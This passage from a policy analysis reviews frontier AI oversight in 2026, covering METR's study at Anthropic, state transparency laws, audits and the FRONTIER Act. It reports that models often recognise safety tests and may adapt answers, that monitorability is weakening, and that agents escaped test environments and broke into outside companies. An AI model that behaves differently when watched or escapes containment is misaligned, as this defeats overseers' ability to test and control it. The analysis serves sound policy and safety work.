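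Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

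In informal polls, staff gave a much higher average estimate for their own work, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures are compatible because some work still has to wait for people or training runs. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole takes about half the time (0.45 + 0.55/12).

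In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and a researcher's hardest decision is often which experiment to run. So progress on open-ended work may have been slower than the index suggests.

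METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which ones it withheld for which purpose. METR did list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

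The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee could still ask AISI, but AISI's access also depends on Anthropic.

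### Compulsory and optional audits

An embedded assessor evaluates how dangerous a company's models are, while an auditor usually checks whether the company has done what it was supposed to do. Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require an audit.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its transparency report must describe what role outside evaluators played. A developer can comply by reporting that they played none. New York's RAISE Act requires more detail on the same topic but no longer requires an audit. The public in both states should therefore learn whether outsiders were involved, but neither law guarantees that they will be.

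| | Must an outsider check the company? | What the developer must disclose about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Its approach to using them, and their role in assessing a new model |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The same topics, with more detail in the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The same topics |

An Illinois audit could catch a company that skips tests it has promised to run. But if the auditor checks the company only against the company's own framework, the audit will be less useful for catching a badly chosen threshold. For example, a company that set its cyber risk threshold far too high could pass every year.

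Auditors will also need time and expertise. METR's study of one question at one company took 2.5 people 11 weeks, and they were specialists who had reviewed the company before. An auditor with a whole framework to cover will have to accept many of the company's statements without retesting the models. The companies deploy the same models everywhere, so a good Illinois audit would also benefit people in California and New York if they can read its results.

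### What a test cannot establish

Even an evaluator with full access sees only a sample of a model's behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). For a model handling a million requests a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

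Newer models often notice that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators want.

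The 96 percent figure does not mean that the model misbehaves when it feels unobserved, or even that it was sure it was being tested. How well the tests predict its behaviour in ordinary use depends largely on how often it has the same suspicion there. If it is just as suspicious, the tests may still be a fair guide. If it rarely suspects anything, most of the test results describe how it behaves when suspicious, which real users seldom see.

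Suppose the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, and testers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 trials. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of those trials, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. Forty clean trials are consistent with misbehaviour in up to about 7 percent of unsuspecting cases, more than 20 times the limit that the full 1,000 seemed to support. The number of unsuspecting trials could be even lower, since the model may have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

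Testers can make their tests more realistic, because inconsistent data or odd tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Companies can also monitor models during training and internal use. OpenAI does both and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. But monitoring depends on properties, such as reasoning that people can read, that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found many of these properties weakening in AISI's pre-release tests, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

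These results make access to training records and internal use more valuable, because a model has less opportunity to adjust its behavior for evaluators over months of ordinary work. They are also a reason to be cautious about any regime that treats a clean test before release as sufficient. The sample inputs and outputs in the Code's Model Reports may help a little, because the AI Office could check them for signs that the model had detected the test.

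### Grading companies from public documents

People with no access can still compare what companies publish with what those companies promised. The tracker of the Seoul commitments and SaferAI's risk management ratings both work this way.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against detailed criteria drawn from each White House commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting unreleased weights.

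A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so a well-guarded company that keeps quiet can get the same score as a careless one. To reduce this problem, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also surveys companies before a panel of experts assigns grades. Anthropic received the highest grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. Companies can explain their practices in the survey, but the panel still has to take their word for much of what they report.

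An overall score can also hide the most serious failure. Suppose a company earned full marks on nine of ten equally weighted commitments and none on securing its model weights. It would score 90 percent, even though a thief could steal the model and remove every other safeguard. The ranking also depends on which commitments are scored. Anthropic ranked first on the Seoul pledge and OpenAI on the White House one, so each could truthfully advertise that it had come first.

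## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

People who grade companies from public documents can't score what the companies don't publish, so most reforms proposed in 2026 would give officials more information. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed from their June discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Trahan has since revised it, so some of the July clauses discussed here may have changed.

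*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two stronger proposals that followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November, was a discussion draft by early December. None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

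### Regular reports on unreleased models

California receives summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from internal use, and New York soon will, but the summaries cover only the assessments a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus more on models the public can't use, with reports on a regular schedule. They cite METR's argument that a schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

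The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer and the department agreed on another schedule. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private assessor that would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The department and the company would receive each report at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften the findings.

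Three months may be too long between reports. If models spend two months in internal use before release and start at random times, one in three would start after one report and be released before the next. No report would then describe that model while it was still internal. Monthly reports would cover all of them.

The July text doesn't estimate the cost, but METR's work at Anthropic, which took two and a half people 11 weeks for one question, is a rough guide. An assessor who did that much work twice a year for each of four risks would need about five full-time people, or roughly $2.5 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each. The top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so this would be less than a thousandth of the company's AI budget. Finding five qualified people would probably be a bigger obstacle than the money.

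Britain has no such bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the UK's approach, but this is a parliamentary committee's view, not government policy. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute accepts that risks now emerge during development, but it wants to develop best practice with companies and is not seeking to mandate it.

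Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is only a first step, because companies also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would be cheap, but a company could disclose a badly chosen threshold and keep using it.

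### Duties that follow the company

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's computation threshold, although their developer is covered. A company-level duty would apply to a developer's most capable models, however little computation they used. It could also address cases where a company's research as a whole has crossed a danger threshold but no single model has, as Anthropic's statements in November suggested.

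The July bill would partly close the gap. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and its assessors would judge a very large developer's governance and monitoring as a whole. But the safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports would still cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend coverage to capable models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute.

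Extending the duty to more models would mean more paperwork for harmless ones, since a large company may have dozens of small models for translation or search. The duty could be limited to models that match or beat the developer's previous best in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking. That would still leave out small companies with one specialised and dangerous model.

### A register of developers

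Starting in January 2027, New York's register will list large developers but not their models. The July bill would create a national register and require developers to renew their registration every year. Private companies would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company. Fees would cover the cost of the register, and a company without a current filing would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

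*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, says it would be useful to see who operates at frontier scale and mentions Safe Superintelligence, which it values at $32 billion. But the register covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company with no product would be left off however much it spent. Dropping the revenue condition would fix this.

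A regulator also can't tell from a list of companies which models to ask about. Developers could add a confidential entry for each frontier model in internal use, with the date staff began relying on it. This would take them little time, though they would need a common definition of when reliance begins.

### Incident reports triggered by surprise

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the state laws require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on what is most likely to change officials' or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology, and security failures. They would use broad triggers for short reports and narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. A company in an emergency could send a simple notice and add the details later.

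The July bill would remove the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as loss of control if the models were above the computation threshold. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

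A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would let the Commerce Department set the thresholds. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to report, and the department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

Surprise is hard to define in law, because a company that expects its agents to misbehave could say that nothing surprised it. A reporting requirement triggered by a breach of the company's written claims would be easier to enforce. If a company has told a regulator that its test environment is isolated and an agent gets out, the company would have to report the escape, whatever its staff expected.

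Researchers have reason to worry about broad reporting triggers. The July text doesn't define loss of control, and its exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't cover it. A researcher who trains a model to disobey inside a sealed environment might have to report every successful experiment. Congress could avoid this by excluding events that stay inside the test environment and reveal no weakness in it.

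The bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, or to law enforcement if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it would not give the victim of a break-in a right to be told. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments should be able to warn vulnerable companies, but requiring the developer to tell victims directly would be faster.

### Sharing reports between governments

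The EU's AI Office may receive a report that would help officials in Washington or London. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. This route needs no new EU law, but somebody has to negotiate the agreements and build a secure system.

They also object that some state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use, which may be the information most relevant to national security. The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and risk summaries from the Commerce Department.

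Each additional recipient increases the risk that trade secrets will leak. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing only the main findings at first and releasing technical details on request. The July text would limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It would let companies redact what they publish, but they would have to justify the redactions and give the department an unredacted copy. An official could then check whether a company had hidden a dangerous result or a genuine secret, which outsiders could not do with METR's report on Anthropic.

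Politics may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after President Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, and that civil society groups support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. But the Trump administration won't publish its own testing framework, so it may be unwilling to share much. Britain would probably be an easier partner, although it has no mandatory incident reports to offer in return.

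### A named owner for each product

To keep companies from leaving the testing to each other, a rule could require every modified model or agent product to have one named party that tests it as a whole, keeps its logs and receives reports of failures.

The July FRONTIER text has no such rule. But it counts a new feature, a new fine-tuning service or the release of weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report. This would improve on the state laws for a developer's own agents, but not for products that other firms build.

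The EU Code already requires signatories to name responsible people inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, explains how to apply this requirement, Commitment 8. There are four roles:

- risk owners manage the risks from the company's models;
- support and monitoring staff help the owners and watch how well they do it;
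- assurance staff check independently whether the measures are adequate;
- those responsible for oversight supervise the whole process.

The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for assigning the roles. If there had been a named risk owner, the OpenAI team that noticed the first warnings in May would have known whom to tell, though the owner would still have had to recognise the danger.

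Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without those, a named owner is mainly someone to blame. A small bookkeeping firm would be in the same position if a law made it the named owner of its payment agent, so a rule for products would also have to require developers to share their test results. Some small firms might give up useful products to avoid the legal responsibility, and the rule would do little about anonymous people who modify open-weight models.

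### A single federal standard

The June draft proposed a three-year suspension of state laws, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A narrower clause in the July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate the users of AI and enforce general laws.

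The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the clause as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The narrower July bill won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed it after opposing the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill overrode state law and offered whistleblowers no route. In September, the group and many others asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

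On paper, the July bill is stronger than the state laws. It would require yearly audits, which only Illinois requires among the states, and impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, including on smaller frontier developers. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The company could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court.

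The main loss would be the states' ability to correct a mistake in the federal rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft by arguing that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Extra enforcers help if federal officials are slow to act, but they can't enforce a duty that the standard leaves out. The states have copied one another's omissions so far, so they would mainly lose the chance to experiment in the future.

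The bill could also leave a temporary gap. Large developers would not need a federal framework or audit until at least a year after it became law, and the summary gives no delay for the clause on state laws. If state duties ended at once, developers could spend at least a year without either. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

The savings for companies would be modest, because the three state laws already require much the same documents. Most of the extra work comes from different deadlines and recipients. A single form that all three states accept would remove much of it without a federal override.

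By December, support for overriding state laws had weakened. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would displace stronger state laws. The Senate's position was less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an unpublished September draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block releases.

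The White House has preferred self-regulation. In September, six companies signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, pledging independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Voluntary commitments can start sooner than any bill, but a company that breaks one faces no set penalty.

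### Would companies stop looking for problems?

If a company must report whatever its tests find but can choose whether to test, it has a reason not to test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test is worth $2 million to the company because it could reveal a fault early. The test has a 20 percent chance of finding something reportable, and a public report would cost $20 million in lost business. The expected cost of reporting is $4 million, so the company can expect to save $2 million by skipping the test.

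Either confidential reporting or a minimum testing duty could make the test worth doing for the company. If a confidential report would cost the company only $5 million, the expected cost falls to $1 million, and the company is better off testing. The same is true if reports stay public but the company is sure to pay a $3 million penalty for skipping the test. The penalty works only if officials can tell that the company skipped the test, which is one reason for audits.

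The July bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so the department could in principle require particular tests. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. But confidentiality can limit the work of outside experts, who did much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could publish the lessons later without the technical details.

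### Which exclusions were deliberate?

Some of the gaps are deliberate. California removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures, New York dropped its audit requirement, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that covered derivatives. The EU exempted research before release. Opponents of reform can fairly point out that these limits were part of the political bargain.

Other gaps look accidental. California's legislators probably didn't intend for a model to have no frontier developer because two companies split its training. The EU's research exemption excludes real-world testing, which suggests that legislators wanted to protect outsiders, but they don't seem to have considered a test that escapes its controlled setting.

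Regulators can clarify an ambiguous term through guidance, but a legislature should decide whether to reverse a compromise it made. California and New York may have good reason to do so, because they settled the text of their laws before the public knew that AI agents had broken into outside companies during testing.

### The smallest change for each gap

| Gap | Smallest change that would address it | Nearest official text by December 2026 |
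|---|---|---|
| Regulators see little of unreleased models | Monthly confidential reports on the most capable models, based on a minimum set of tests | July FRONTIER text, with reports every three months |
| EU law is unclear about in-house models | Commission guidance that says when internal use counts as placing a model on the market | Existing Commission guidelines, which are not binding |
| A covered company's efficient models fall below the threshold | Apply its duties to its most capable models, whatever computation they took | July FRONTIER text covers company governance but keeps the 10^26 threshold |
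| A well-funded developer with no sales stays out of view | Register every developer that trains a frontier model, with no revenue test | New York's register and the July FRONTIER text, both limited to large developers |
| Loss of control without injury goes unreported | Remove the injury condition | July FRONTIER text; Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department set thresholds |
| Organisations that agents break into have no right to be told | Require the developer to notify them | None of the clauses described here |
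| Reports stay with one government | Sign confidentiality agreements under Article 78(5) | The AI Act already allows it |
| New tools don't trigger a new assessment | Count risky new features as substantial modifications | July FRONTIER text, for the developer's own changes |
| Nobody has to test a modified model or agent product as a whole | Name one responsible party and require the developer to share relevant test results | The Commission's study covers roles inside one company only |
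| State officials can't stop a dangerous release | Create a temporary emergency power with a right of appeal | July FRONTIER text, as a federal power |
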